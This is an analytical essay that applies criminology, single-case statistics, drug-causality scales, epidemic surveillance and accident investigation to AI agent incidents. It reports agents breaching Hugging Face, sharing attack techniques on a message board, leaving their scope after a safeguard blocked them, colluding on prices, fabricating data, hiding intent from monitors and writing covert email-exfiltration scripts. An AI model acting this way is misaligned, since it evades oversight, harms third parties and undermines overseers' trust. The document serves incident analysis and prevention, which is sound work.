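| Incident | Setting | Source | Actor attribution | Causal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | Evaluation that affected a third party | Developer, victim and METR | High | Medium, contested |
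| AISI's July tests | Government evaluation | Government | High | Medium |
| Leaked access key and made-up data | Training | Developer | High | Low |
| Price collusion between agents | Economic experiment | Journal article and preprint | High | High |
| Blog post attacking a software maintainer | Ordinary deployment | Victim | Low | Low |

The full profile has 16 entries, some of which group several incidents. Lemieux and Abouzeid give a high causal rating only to cases with a controlled comparison or independent corroboration. They have high confidence in who acted in 13 entries, but high confidence in why in only one, the price-collusion experiment. This may be the study's most useful result for an auditor, because it shows how rarely the published record supports a firm explanation, even when it is clear which system was responsible.

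The study also limits how strongly it states its conclusions, using three levels:

- Structural correspondence means that the incident has the shape the theory describes.
- Explanatory plausibility means that the theory accounts for the sequence of events at least as well as its rivals do.
- Causal support means that some evidence separates the theory from its rivals.

A theory needs a likelihood ratio well above 1 against its best rival to have causal support, but it can reach either of the lower levels with a ratio of about 1.

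### Which theories fitted

Lemieux and Abouzeid considered 11 families of theory. Routine activity theory fitted with little modification. It holds that a crime occurs when a likely offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is present. Later versions add a "handler", who restrains the offender, and a "place manager", who controls the setting.

At OpenAI, no monitor was reading the agents' reasoning, so the handler was missing. The place manager was too permissive, because the software repository let agents reach the outside world. Hugging Face's security software detected the attack but failed to alert the team on call, so it was not a capable guardian. In AISI's tests, the guardians were a maintainer, who refused the malicious code, and a member of the public, who opened it only inside an isolated environment.

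The theory transfers easily because it assumes the offender has a motive. Auditors can use it to identify where a control was missing without claiming to know what an agent wanted.

Theories of organisational deviance, which explain how institutions drift into breaking rules, fitted too. An internal OpenAI team noticed problematic behaviour in late May, but the warning did not lead to an adequate response. The field's well-known idea that organisations gradually come to accept anomalies as normal remains a hypothesis here, because a single episode per organisation cannot show repeated acceptance.

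Lemieux and Abouzeid rate strain theory as a partial match for AISI's incidents. Robert Merton argued in 1938 that people under pressure to reach a goal find their own means when they lack legitimate ones. This describes one of the incidents well. A security service blocked an agent's download from an Australian government health agency. Within minutes the agent probed the site for a weakness, and it then fetched the same public file from a test server. But the theory cannot fully explain the incidents, because some correctly instructed agents had a legitimate route and still went outside their scope. Lemieux and Abouzeid give a full rating to a later addition to the theory, that illegitimate means must also be within reach.

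### Where the transfer failed

The theories that failed mostly depend on human feelings or relationships. General strain theory, which is related to Merton's earlier theory, explains crime through negative emotions such as anger, which the study does not attribute to agents. In social control theory, attachments to family, school and work keep people from offending. Most of these attachments have no equivalent for an AI agent.

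Self-control theory's failure was more informative. The theory associates offending with impulsiveness and short-term thinking, but the agents in Anthropic's incidents kept working for roughly 10 to 34 hours. If a theory of machine deviance needs a comparable trait, persistence is a better candidate than impulsiveness.

No cases in the record fit classical deterrence theory, in which offenders anticipate a punishment. A narrower version, restrictive deterrence, fits better. It holds that punishment changes how people offend without stopping them, as when drug dealers learn to spot undercover police. Similarly, in experiments that penalised visible reasoning, models hid their intent and continued to misbehave. Lemieux and Abouzeid treat this as an analogy that is useful for prevention, and do not claim that the mechanism is the same.

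Social learning theory was harder to judge. Agents at OpenAI passed attack techniques to one another through the message board, which looks like learning from peers, but copies of one model may respond alike to the same material without any learning. To tell these apart, researchers would need logs of what each agent had read beforehand and some runs without a shared channel.

Each theory also has a simpler technical alternative. Reward hacking explains the made-up data at least as well as strain theory does, and unclear authorisation explains much of what happened at Anthropic and AISI. Lemieux and Abouzeid accept this and say that their comparison of incidents provides no evidence for choosing between the explanations. They think the criminological theories give a better idea of where to intervene. Reward hacking directs attention to the reward, while strain theory suggests giving the agent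 an approved way to report that a task is impossible.

They allocate responsibility for prevention in the same way. Developers have the main share for most types of incident because they are best placed to restrain the agent. Evaluation partners, software registries and the operators of deployed agents also have shares. The allocation concerns who should act in future, not blame or legal liability.

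They also do not think every departure from a rule should be trained away, since an agent that raises a safety concern may be departing from its instructions. They propose that a departure can be properly reviewed if it is authorised or within scope, visible at the time to whoever is entitled to object, open to being overruled by a person, and logged. Meeting these conditions does not make a departure acceptable, because a visible act can still be harmful.

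### Objections and replies

The theories were built for people, and a word like "guardian" may not mean the same thing when the offender is a program. Lemieux and Abouzeid therefore assessed each concept separately and recorded whether its mechanism carries over, or only its structure or vocabulary. This is a reasonable safeguard, but one of their main findings is still circular. They proposed that theories about opportunities and controls would transfer better than theories about feelings, and found that they did. Since they had decided beforehand not to attribute feelings to agents, it is hard to see how the result could have been different.

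The ratings also involve judgement. The two authors coded the incidents independently before resolving their disagreements, but the main text gives no figure for how often they agreed.

Another objection is that the study counts related incidents separately. It has one entry for OpenAI's agents using the software repository as a message board during training and another for the Hugging Face intrusion, which grew out of the same practice. The total of 18 incidents is also hard to reconstruct. Taken at face value, the 16 entries describe at least 21, because one covers four incidents at Anthropic and another covers three attempts to probe data providers. Lemieux and Abouzeid say that a supplementary inventory reconciles the numbers. They also say that incidents sharing an organisation and an environment are not independent replications, so citing "18 incidents" as 18 separate confirmations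 would misuse the study.

The most serious objection is that every case is in the study because something went wrong and somebody disclosed it. Political scientists call this selecting on the outcome, and it makes some theories almost impossible to refute. If an agent has reached a system it should not have reached, the controls have failed somewhere, so an investigator who looks for a missing handler, guardian or place manager will nearly always find that one was missing. This finding barely supports the theory, because it would be almost as likely if the theory were false (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

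Lemieux and Abouzeid's collection has no documented negative cases, meaning comparable situations in which no agent departed from the rules. They say it therefore cannot show how common such departures are, or which conditions are necessary or sufficient for them.

They concede slightly too much about necessary conditions. A collection of incidents can't establish that a condition is necessary, but a single incident without that condition can refute the claim that it is. AISI's agents left their scope even when correctly instructed, which counted against the claim that faulty prompts are necessary, and nobody had to examine an uneventful run to see this. Refuting the claim that faulty prompts are sufficient does require an uneventful run, in which an agent with a faulty prompt stayed within its scope.

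### What uneventful runs would add

AISI's tests could supply such cases, because 112 of the 122 runs included no unsanctioned action. Suppose, as an invented example, that six of the ten incident runs had the faulty prompt. What follows from this depends entirely on the other runs:

| Runs with the faulty prompt (of 122) | Incident rate with the faulty prompt | Incident rate without it |
|---|---|---|
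| 40 | 6 of 40 (15%) | 4 of 82 (5%) |
| 73 | 6 of 73 (8%) | 4 of 49 (8%) |

In the first case, agents with the faulty prompt went outside their scope about three times as often as agents without it, while in the second the prompt made no difference. The ten incident runs are identical in both cases, so an auditor could not determine which case was real, however closely they examined those runs.

Ten incidents would still leave a lot of uncertainty. In the first case, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.9 to 10, and that assumes the runs were independent. The comparison would also need to account for the model and the cyber range, since Mythos 5 might have received the faulty prompt more often than the other models.

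The Hugging Face records also contain negative cases. Some agents read message-board posts about the attack and refused to join, and one called it "clearly unethical". They had the same kind of access as the agents that took part, much as the Salvadorans who stayed out of the insurgency lived under the same government as those who joined.

Lemieux and Abouzeid suggest using these records to test neutralisation theory, the idea that offenders justify breaking a rule to themselves before they break it. Criminologists have never been able to test this directly on people, because they hear the justifications only afterwards. An agent's reasoning trace comes before the act, so researchers could check whether agents that wrote such a justification went on to join the attack more often than agents that did not. The test would work even if the traces misstate the agents' real reasons, because it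 measures only whether the text predicts the action.

To test strain theory, the study calls for comparing solved and unsolved tasks under identical safeguards. This could show whether agents exceed their scope more often when the legitimate route is blocked.

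## Single-case methods from medicine and neuropsychology

Doctors and neuropsychologists often have to draw conclusions from one patient. They may need to decide whether the patient's abilities are unusual, or whether a drug caused an illness. Auditors have similar problems when they judge a single new model or incident.

### Dissociation

Neuropsychologists study how brain injuries and genetic conditions affect the mind. An important kind of evidence is a dissociation, in which a patient does badly on one task but normally on another. *Genetic contributions to visuospatial cognition in Williams syndrome* describes HR, a patient who lacked only some of the genes usually missing in that rare condition. On one test, her verbal score was at the ninth percentile and her spatial score at the fourth, but her non-verbal reasoning was at the 45th. Another patient, JB, did badly on every measure of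 that test. A general difficulty with tests could explain JB's scores but not HR's.

In a double dissociation, one patient is impaired in one ability but not another, and a second patient has the reverse pattern. Neuropsychologists have traditionally taken this as evidence that the two abilities depend on separate processes, but the inference isn't secure. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1993 study by Plaut and Shallice in which graded damage to a neural network produced opposite deficits, although the network had no separate modules.

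An inability argument can rely on a dissociation in a model's capabilities. For example, a developer might claim that a model finds software flaws well but plans too poorly to break into a network. Even if that is true, the two abilities may not be separate, and training that improves one may also improve the other.

### The Crawford–Howell test

To call a score unusual, one has to know what is usual, and a researcher may have only a few healthy people for comparison. In 1998 John Crawford and David Howell published a test for this situation:

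t = (x − m) / (s√((n+1)/n))

Here x is the individual's score, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of n controls. The researcher compares t with the t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution because s is an estimate.

The square root combines two sources of variation. If the individual comes from the same population as the controls, the individual's score has a variance of about s², and the controls' mean has a variance of about s²/n. The difference between them therefore has a variance of s²(1 + 1/n).

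Applying the test to AI models is an analogy, and the numbers here are invented. Suppose eight earlier models have a mean score of 40 with a standard deviation of 10, and a new model scores 70. The denominator is 10 × √(9/8), or 10.6, so t is about 2.83 with 7 degrees of freedom. A model from the same population as the earlier ones would score at least this high about 1.3% of the time.

The ordinary z-score is (70 − 40)/10 = 3, a probability of 0.13%, or 1 in 741. The z-score makes the result look more than nine times as rare because it treats the mean and standard deviation of eight models as if they were known exactly. *A taste for words and sounds*, a case study of synaesthesia, warns that z-scores overstate abnormality in this way with fewer than 50 controls. With eight controls, an auditor using the usual z cut-off of 1.96 would flag about 11% of ordinary models instead of the intended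 5%.

The figure of 3 is still useful as a measure of how large the difference is. *Recovery from Adolescent Anorexia Nervosa and Associations with Diurnal Patterns* uses a closely related index, z_CC, alongside the t-test. The index gives the distance between the case and a typical control in standard deviations, but doesn't measure how rare that distance is.

A dissociation requires a further test, of the difference between the two scores. Suppose the new model scores 70 at finding flaws and 55 at planning, and the earlier models averaged 40 on both with a standard deviation of 10. The planning score gives a t of only 1.41, so the flaw-finding score is unusual and the planning score is not. This does not show that the two scores differ by an unusual amount.

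*Attentional bias towards and away from fearful faces*, a study of a patient with brain damage, used a separate test by Crawford and Garthwaite for differences between scores. When both scores are on the same scale, one can apply the formula directly to the differences. If the earlier models' differences had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 8, the new model's difference of 15 would give a t of 1.77. A difference at least this large, in either direction, would occur by chance about 12% of the time, so the 15-point difference would be weak evidence of a dissociation.

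### Why successive models are not a random sample

The test assumes that the controls are independent draws from a population to which the new case might also belong. Successive AI models don't satisfy this assumption. Developers try to make each model better than the last, and they reuse data, code and sometimes weights from earlier models. If a new model beats the average of its predecessors, that may show only that development continued as usual.

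Suppose the eight scores rose by an average of 3.4 points per release, with a standard deviation of 6 around the trend line. The line predicts 55.3 for the ninth model, so a score of 70 is 14.7 points above the prediction. Once we allow for uncertainty in the line, t is 1.94 with 6 degrees of freedom. A score this far above the line would occur about 5% of the time, compared with 1.3% when we ignored the trend.

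Neuropsychologists make similar adjustments. *Disentangling interoception*, a study of stroke patients, used a version of the test that adjusts for depression symptoms. Auditors could adjust for a model's release date in the same way, but a new model is always released later than the models it is compared with, so the calculation assumes that the earlier trend continues.

The choice of controls can also affect the result. *Implicit Extraversion Face–Trait Judgements in Developmental Prosopagnosia*, a study of people who have difficulty recognising faces, compared each participant with younger adults, older adults and both groups combined, and the classifications were the same each time. An auditor could likewise compare a model with the developer's earlier models and with rivals released at about the same time. If the verdict depends on the comparison group, the auditor should report that.

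### Language models and aphasia

In 2026 several research groups applied ideas from neuropsychology to language models. They damaged models, for example by setting some of the weights to zero, and looked for errors like those of people with aphasia, a loss of language ability that often follows a stroke. They were studying how models and brains organise language, so their results are not audit evidence.

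*Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) compares damaged versions of LLaVA 1.6, a model that can name pictures, with patients who have aphasia. LLaVA chooses among words with related meanings but has no stage that assembles the sounds of a word. Yang and colleagues therefore predicted that the damaged models and the patients would make errors of meaning, such as "dog" for a cat, on the same pictures. They expected no such match for errors of sound, such as "mat" for a cat.

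Researchers added random noise to LLaVA's weights and compared about 37 million of its attempts to name 175 pictures with the answers 88 patients gave to the same pictures. For six of eight response types, the pictures that often drew that type of response from patients also tended to draw it from the model, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.50. The correlations for the other two types were only 0.11 for real words that sound like the right one and 0.08 for invented words that don't resemble it.

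This result of six matches and two mismatches fits the theory, but it is weaker confirmation than it appears, because Yang and colleagues had made clear predictions for only six of the eight types. They considered the other two, invented words that resemble the right one and failures to respond, ambiguous.

Roll and colleagues found less similarity between models and patients. They set weights to zero in five models with about a billion parameters each and compared the symptoms in 112,426 outputs with those in 6,000 responses from people with and without aphasia. Every symptom they looked for appeared in the models, but the mix was largely unlike that of patients. Some damaged models resembled one type of aphasia more than others but still differed greatly from people who had it.

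*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) took a more targeted approach, training a classifier to distinguish aphasic speech from the garbled text that damaged models often produce, and using it to choose which components to disable. This produced the intended kind of output in 38 of 42 settings. The researchers also used the classifier to measure success, so its accuracy matters; human experts agreed with 90% of its labels. The components involved in different types of aphasia overlapped considerably, and the researchers do not claim that these components correspond to separate brain regions.

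*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) uses the Western Aphasia Battery, a clinical test, but drops the items that a text-only model can't attempt and rescales the rest. The resulting score has the same name and range as a patient's score but doesn't measure quite the same thing. Auditors also have this problem when they give models tests written for people.

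### The Naranjo scale

When a patient becomes ill after taking a drug, the illness may be a side effect or a coincidence. Naranjo and colleagues published a questionnaire for judging such cases in 1981, and it is still one of the most widely used. It has ten questions whose answers add or subtract points, and "don't know" counts as zero. The total can range from −4 to 13. The standard thresholds, as Lopez, Boccia and Sessa (2026), in *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*, give them, are:

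- 0 or less: doubtful
- 1 to 4: possible
- 5 to 8: probable
- 9 or more: definite

Two of the questions concern withdrawing the drug and reintroducing it. Symptoms caused by the drug should usually fade when the patient stops taking it, but improvement is only modest evidence because many illnesses improve anyway. If the symptoms return when the patient takes the drug again, coincidence becomes much less plausible.

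Suppose that symptoms would fade by chance half the time after a drug is stopped and return by chance 5% of the time after it is restarted, and that both are certain if the drug is the cause. The likelihood ratios are then 2 for the recovery and 20 for the return. Adding points is like adding the logarithms of likelihood ratios, so on these invented figures a return of symptoms should count more than four times as much as a recovery, whereas the Naranjo scale counts it twice as much.

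Reintroduction can also mislead. *Oral semaglutide-associated depression in a patient with type 2 diabetes mellitus* describes a patient whose depression improved after they stopped taking the drug and returned after they restarted it. The case scored 7, or "probable". But the drug has a half-life of about a week, so roughly a quarter of it was still in the patient's body after the two-week break. The patient's mood also seemed to worsen before the dose went back up. The paper therefore treats the reintroduction as supportive evidence rather than confirmation.

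### Mapping the scale onto an AI incident

Nobody appears to have published a Naranjo score for an AI incident. Lopez and colleagues used language models to help apply the scale to drugs. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* comes closer, because it discusses how regulators assess whether a drug caused harm and notes that monitoring of medical AI puts less emphasis on understanding errors.

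The following mapping is therefore only an analogy. The "drug" is a condition that may have caused an incident, such as a faulty prompt, and the "reaction" is an agent's out-of-scope action.

| Naranjo question | Yes / no | Equivalent for an AI incident | What an answer requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there conclusive earlier reports of this reaction? | +1 / 0 | Has an investigation firmly linked this condition to this behaviour? | Published causal findings, which are rare |
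| 2. Did the reaction come after the drug? | +2 / −1 | Did the behaviour begin after the condition was present? | Logs with times |
| 3. Did it improve after withdrawal or a specific antidote? | +1 / 0 | Does it stop when investigators remove the condition? | Repeated runs of the same model |
| 4. Did it return after reintroduction? | +2 / −1 | Does it return when they restore the condition? | Repeated runs of the same model |
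| 5. Could something else have caused it? | −1 / +2 | Could something else have caused it? | Evidence about rival explanations |
| 6. Did it return with a placebo? | −1 / +1 | Does it occur after an irrelevant change to the prompt? | Repeated runs of the same model |
| 7. Was the drug in the blood at a toxic level? | +1 / 0 | No clear equivalent | Not answerable |
| 8. Did severity change with the dose? | +1 / 0 | Is it more frequent when more of the tasks are impossible? | Runs at several levels |
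| 9. Did the patient react to a similar drug before? | +1 / 0 | Has this model behaved like this under similar conditions? | The developer's earlier logs |
| 10. Does objective evidence confirm the reaction? | +1 / 0 | Do the affected system's records confirm the action? | Logs from that system |

An investigator who has good logs but no access to the model could usually answer questions 2, 5 and 10. If the action followed the faulty prompt, the affected system's records confirm the action and another cause was possible, the total is 2, or "possible". If repeated runs also gave favourable answers to questions 3, 4, 6 and 8, the total would rise to 7, or "probable". Question 5 would often count against the suspected condition, because open internet access or a general tendency to cheat could usually explain the action too.

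Withdrawal and reintroduction are easier with a model than with a patient because investigators can restart the model many times, as Anthropic did in its replications. But one run is rarely enough. If an agent leaves its scope in 20% of runs, a run after someone corrects the prompt has an 80% chance of being clean even if the correction did nothing, and a 100% chance if the correction prevents the behaviour completely. The likelihood ratio from one clean run is therefore only 1.25, and it takes 14 clean runs for the combined ratio to exceed 20. With that many runs, the measured rates are more informative than a points total.

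Earlier runs of an AI agent can affect later ones, much as a drug left in the body can affect the results of the next treatment. In UK AISI's tests, agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had left behind. An investigator who corrected the prompt without resetting the environment could not isolate the effect of the correction.

The questions also apply when a chatbot is suspected of harming a person. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a woman who became psychotic while using a chatbot heavily. Her delusions resolved after hospital treatment but returned three months later, while she was still using chatbots heavily. By then she had also stopped her antipsychotic medication and restarted prescription stimulants, so the case doesn't show which of these caused the relapse. Her chat logs did show that the chatbot had encouraged her delusions.

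In another case, listed in the AI Incident Database, a man consulted ChatGPT before changing his diet and arrived at an emergency department three months later with paranoia. His doctors had no chat log and could not establish what advice he had received, according to Health Tech World's *Journal warns against using ChatGPT for health*. When they asked ChatGPT about replacing chloride themselves, its answer included bromide, a substance once used as a sedative. This showed that ChatGPT could suggest bromide, but not that it had suggested it to him.

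*Digital Adverse Events* proposes recording harms that follow chatbot use without assuming that the chatbot caused them. By contrast, Sidhu and colleagues propose an incident report form with a causality field, which has options such as "data issue" and "model issue". That field records the suspected kind of cause but not how strong the evidence for it is. A few of Naranjo's questions could help to establish that strength.

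### How reliable the scale is

Researchers often measure agreement between assessors with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment* (2011), Gallagher, Kirkham and colleagues had seven assessors apply the Naranjo scale to two sets of 40 suspected drug reactions. Agreement was moderate for both sets, with kappas of 0.45 and 0.44.

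Gallagher and colleagues also found that the scale gave a verdict of "definite" in only 12 of 560 assessments, although the assessors unanimously considered several cases definite. One reason is that a "don't know" answer adds nothing to the total score. They also point out that nobody has justified the scale's weights or thresholds.

Seven assessors designed a flowchart to replace the points system. When they used it on the second set of cases, their agreement reached a kappa of 0.60. With an earlier version, kappa was only 0.27 and 0.13 on two sets of ten cases. People who didn't design the flowchart might agree less. A similar tool for AI incidents would probably need several revisions too.

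Missing information can even make a particular verdict impossible. For *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues, 2026), experts scored 723 reports sent to the US drug regulator. Questions 7, 8 and 9 scored zero in every case because the reports lacked the necessary data, and question 2 scored zero in 99% of cases because the reports lacked treatment dates. A report with zeros on all four questions can score at most 8, so it cannot count as "definite".

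GPT-5.2 often gave the full two points for question 2 anyway, inferring the timing from context. An auditor who uses a model to score incident reports should check whether it does the same.

Lopez and colleagues found the weakest agreement on question 5, about alternative causes. Assessments made with AI help matched the experts' answers 85.4% of the time, but answers would often have matched by chance, so kappa was only 0.27. The answer to this question can change the total score by three points, and it is one of the hardest questions to answer about an AI incident.

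### Epidemic surveillance applied to AI incidents

Public-health agencies have to act during an epidemic even though their case counts are incomplete. They often classify the situation into phases, such as emergence, acceleration and decline, and match their response to the phase. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tried this approach on AI incidents. They define six phases:

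1. No evidenced occurrence
2. Rare occurrence
3. Rapid expansion, without effective controls
4. Endemic and unmitigated, with a persistently high rate
5. Endemic and mitigated, with a lower rate and less severe harm
6. Rare and mitigated

They wanted to infer the phase from the AIID after correcting for reporting delays, usage and media attention. Self-driving cars were a rare case where the method could be checked, because California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report each collision within ten days and their total mileage every year.

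The phases inferred from the AIID matched those inferred from the mandatory reports in 15.3% of 85 months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Kappa was (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097), or 0.062, which is close to no agreement beyond chance. (The dates given for the comparison, January 2019 to February 2025, cover only 74 months.)

Much of the disagreement came from months without press coverage. The method assigned 46 months to "no evidenced occurrence" in the AIID data and none in the mandatory data. In the other 39 months, the phases matched 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance. Reporting delays don't explain the difference, because allowing for a two-month lag raised the correlation between the monthly counts only from 0.12 to 0.20.

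The mandatory reports measure risk imperfectly. The two records would also differ somewhat even if both were complete, because the mandatory reports include minor collisions that the press would probably ignore, and the AIID includes some incidents outside California and others involving Teslas under human supervision. Still, the result shows that this method could not recover the pattern in the mandatory reports from press coverage alone.

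The number of AIID incidents per month was flat, but the number per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues conclude that growth in driving, rather than declining safety, accounts for the incidents. However, the p-value for the fall was 0.27, so the data are also compatible with a constant rate per mile.

The researchers argue that experts can do better by reading the incidents with knowledge of the industry. In the AIID, they identified Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in California in 2022 and its departure after an incident in 2023. Two of these changes matched important shifts in the mandatory data. This is a plausible demonstration, but the researchers did the reading themselves after analysing both records, so it is weak evidence of how a panel without the mandatory data would perform. They also acknowledge that their reading identified changes in the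 amount of driving, not in risk per vehicle.

Deepfakes (fake images, audio or video of real people) had no mandatory record to check against. The method found a lasting rise in March 2022, and this result held when the researchers varied their settings. The full classification rules labelled the phase "endemic and mitigated", but Abraham and colleagues used their judgement and chose "endemic and unmitigated" because they saw no evidence that any measure had reduced the underlying risk.

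California's mileage figures are an exception. Mengesha and colleagues note that usage data do not exist or are not public for most other AI harms. They treat the harm recorded in public databases as a minimum, and an auditor can do the same with recorded incidents involving frontier models.

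## Accident investigation and precursor analysis from safety engineering

Public-health methods need many cases, but safety engineers often have to learn from a single accident or near miss. Aviation has the best-known system for investigating accidents, and nuclear engineers have a method for calculating how close a near miss came to disaster.

### How an aviation investigation works

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents, beginning by taking control of the wreckage and the flight recorders. The airline and the manufacturer can't remove or test parts without the board's permission, so a company that may be at fault has little chance to lose or alter evidence.

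These companies still take part because they know the aircraft best. The NTSB invites them, along with unions and other organisations, to become "parties" that supply technical experts. The experts help gather facts under an NTSB investigator, but the board excludes lawyers and insurers, and alone decides the probable cause. Wei and Heim (2026) write in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that companies are more willing to cooperate because taking part gives them access to information about the accident.

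Under international rules, aviation accident investigations are meant to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame or liability. US law also bars litigants from using the National Transportation Safety Board's report as evidence in a suit for damages. Courts and regulators can still punish a company, but they have to build their own case. These protections make it less risky for a pilot or an engineer to admit a mistake to investigators.

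Investigators can avoid assigning blame and still identify who made which decisions. In January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the accident to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA had let helicopters fly close to the airport with no safeguards to separate them from airplanes, and had failed to review data and act on recommendations to move the helicopters.

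An NTSB investigation ends with recommendations that the board cannot enforce. After the Washington collision, the House and the Senate passed competing safety bills, and 18 months after the accident the board's chair was still urging Congress to reconcile them.

### Proposals to investigate AI incidents in the same way

Investigators of AI incidents have much weaker powers. For example, METR examined the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation, using logs that OpenAI held. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* reports that AI companies largely manage investigations of their own breaches, and that critics consider this a conflict of interest.

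In September 2026 Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill to create a five-member Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*, the board would have no regulatory role, but it could subpoena evidence and would have to publish its findings and recommendations. It would also receive voluntary, anonymised reports of near misses. In November lawmakers from both parties proposed a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

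Wei and Heim's comparison of nine US industries helps explain why such a board might do better without regulatory powers. A reporting system can help an industry learn or hold companies to account, but few systems do both, because people are reluctant to report their mistakes to an agency that can fine them. The FAA therefore had NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, run aviation's voluntary reporting system. NASA can also guarantee anonymity, which would be harder in frontier AI because there are so few developers that a report with enough detail to be useful would often identify the company.

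The other industries differ mainly in who reports. Pesticides can harm people far from the manufacturer, so farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and state governments contribute information. Wei and Heim expect knowledge of AI incidents to be at least as scattered. The US database of dam incidents draws on federal programmes, engineers and private collections, whereas most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society.

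The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also looked to other industries in a September 2026 brief on the Hugging Face incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief's web page presents the kind of incident reporting used in aviation and medicine as an option and says that the brief makes no recommendations, so Bouke's statement that the panel "called for" such reporting is slightly too strong. The page does give a good reason to share reports: no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern.

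In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, panel member Qinghua Lu credits incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards with helping aviation, medicine and cybersecurity manage high-risk systems. Lu adds that these practices may not be enough as AI agents become more capable and harder to monitor.

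### Root causes and failed controls

Accident investigators often keep asking "why?" until they reach a root cause, but it is hard to know where to stop. One investigator might conclude that agents attacked Hugging Face because they were misaligned, and another that they were able to because a shared software repository gave them internet access. Both may be right, but the first would recommend changes to training and the second changes to the network.

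Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a method called Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST) that doesn't look for a single root cause. It treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits. The investigator works through five steps:

1. Establish what happened, and which hazard led to the loss.
2. Map the controls that should have prevented it, including managers and regulators as well as equipment.
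3. For each control, work out what it should have done, what it did, and why people's decisions made sense to them at the time.
4. Look for weaknesses in the system as a whole, such as poor communication or gradual changes that nobody reviewed.
5. Recommend improvements and check later whether they worked.

For the Hugging Face intrusion, the third step might begin like this:

| Control | What happened | What an investigator would ask next |
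|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Agents reached the internet through the shared repository | Why did the repository have outside access, and who could have removed it? |
| Approval to restart | OpenAI approved a restart after agents had gained administrator access | What did the people who approved it know about the earlier message boards? |
| Monitoring | No monitor was reading the agents' reasoning | Did anyone assume that another safeguard would catch a problem? |
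| Hugging Face's alerts | Security software detected the attack but did not alert the team on call | Who had set the alert rules, and had anyone tested them? |

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes a framework for AI that also draws on safety-critical industries. It divides causes into system factors, such as training and design choices; contextual factors, such as the agent's inputs; and cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding an observation. Investigators can use these categories to form hypotheses about an incident. But the framework treats an incident as the result of a chain of causes, while investigators using CAST also ask why the people in charge of the system let those causes develop.

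Several critics think that inquiries into the Hugging Face incident pay too little attention to those people. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) argues that an investigation that focuses on the model's behaviour rather than on its design environment and management's decisions could end up making the company's defence for it. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) makes a similar complaint about the UN brief.

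The panel's press release gave neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, so the complaint about the brief is mostly about emphasis. An investigator using CAST would examine both the agents' behaviour and the company's decisions. The critics also want someone held accountable, which an aviation-style investigation leaves to courts and regulators.

As with routine activity theory, an investigator using CAST will nearly always find a failed control after an accident. CAST also doesn't measure how much each failure mattered. Precursor analysis is an attempt to assign numbers to the controls.

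### Precursor analysis in nuclear power

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor was running at low power, and its core was undamaged. In March 1979 a similar sequence of events at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted part of the reactor's core.

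The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission now looks for such warnings through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. For each event, analysts start with a model of the plant that shows which combinations of failures would damage the core. They set the probability of every failure that occurred to 1. Equipment that worked keeps its usual probability of failure, because the analysts want to know what could have happened as well as what did. They then calculate:

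P(accident | near miss) = P(all remaining barriers fail | the observed failures)

The commission counts an event as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

### An invented example for an AI agent

Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes a near miss that OpenAI disclosed in November 2026. After an agent's context (the text it was working from) was reset, it wrote scripts intended to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspected, but was not certain, that the cause was training meant to help models resist prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads).

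The following calculation uses invented barriers and probabilities for a similar event. Suppose an agent writes such a script in one run out of 10,000. Three barriers could then prevent a leak: the agent may abandon the script, a permission check may block it, and a filter may stop the outgoing mail. Each fails 5% of the time.

If the barriers fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. Before the event, the chance of a leak in any one run was 1 in 80 million. Once the agent has written the script, the analyst replaces the 1 in 10,000 chance of that happening with 1, and the chance of a leak rises to 1 in 8,000. The analyst still gives the first barrier a 5% chance of failure, even though the agent abandoned the script.

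The barriers might not be independent, however. An agent that was determined to get the email out would be less likely to abandon the script and more likely to disguise it, which could defeat both the permission check and the filter. Let q be each barrier's probability of failure, and β the share of its failures that come from a cause that defeats all three. Then:

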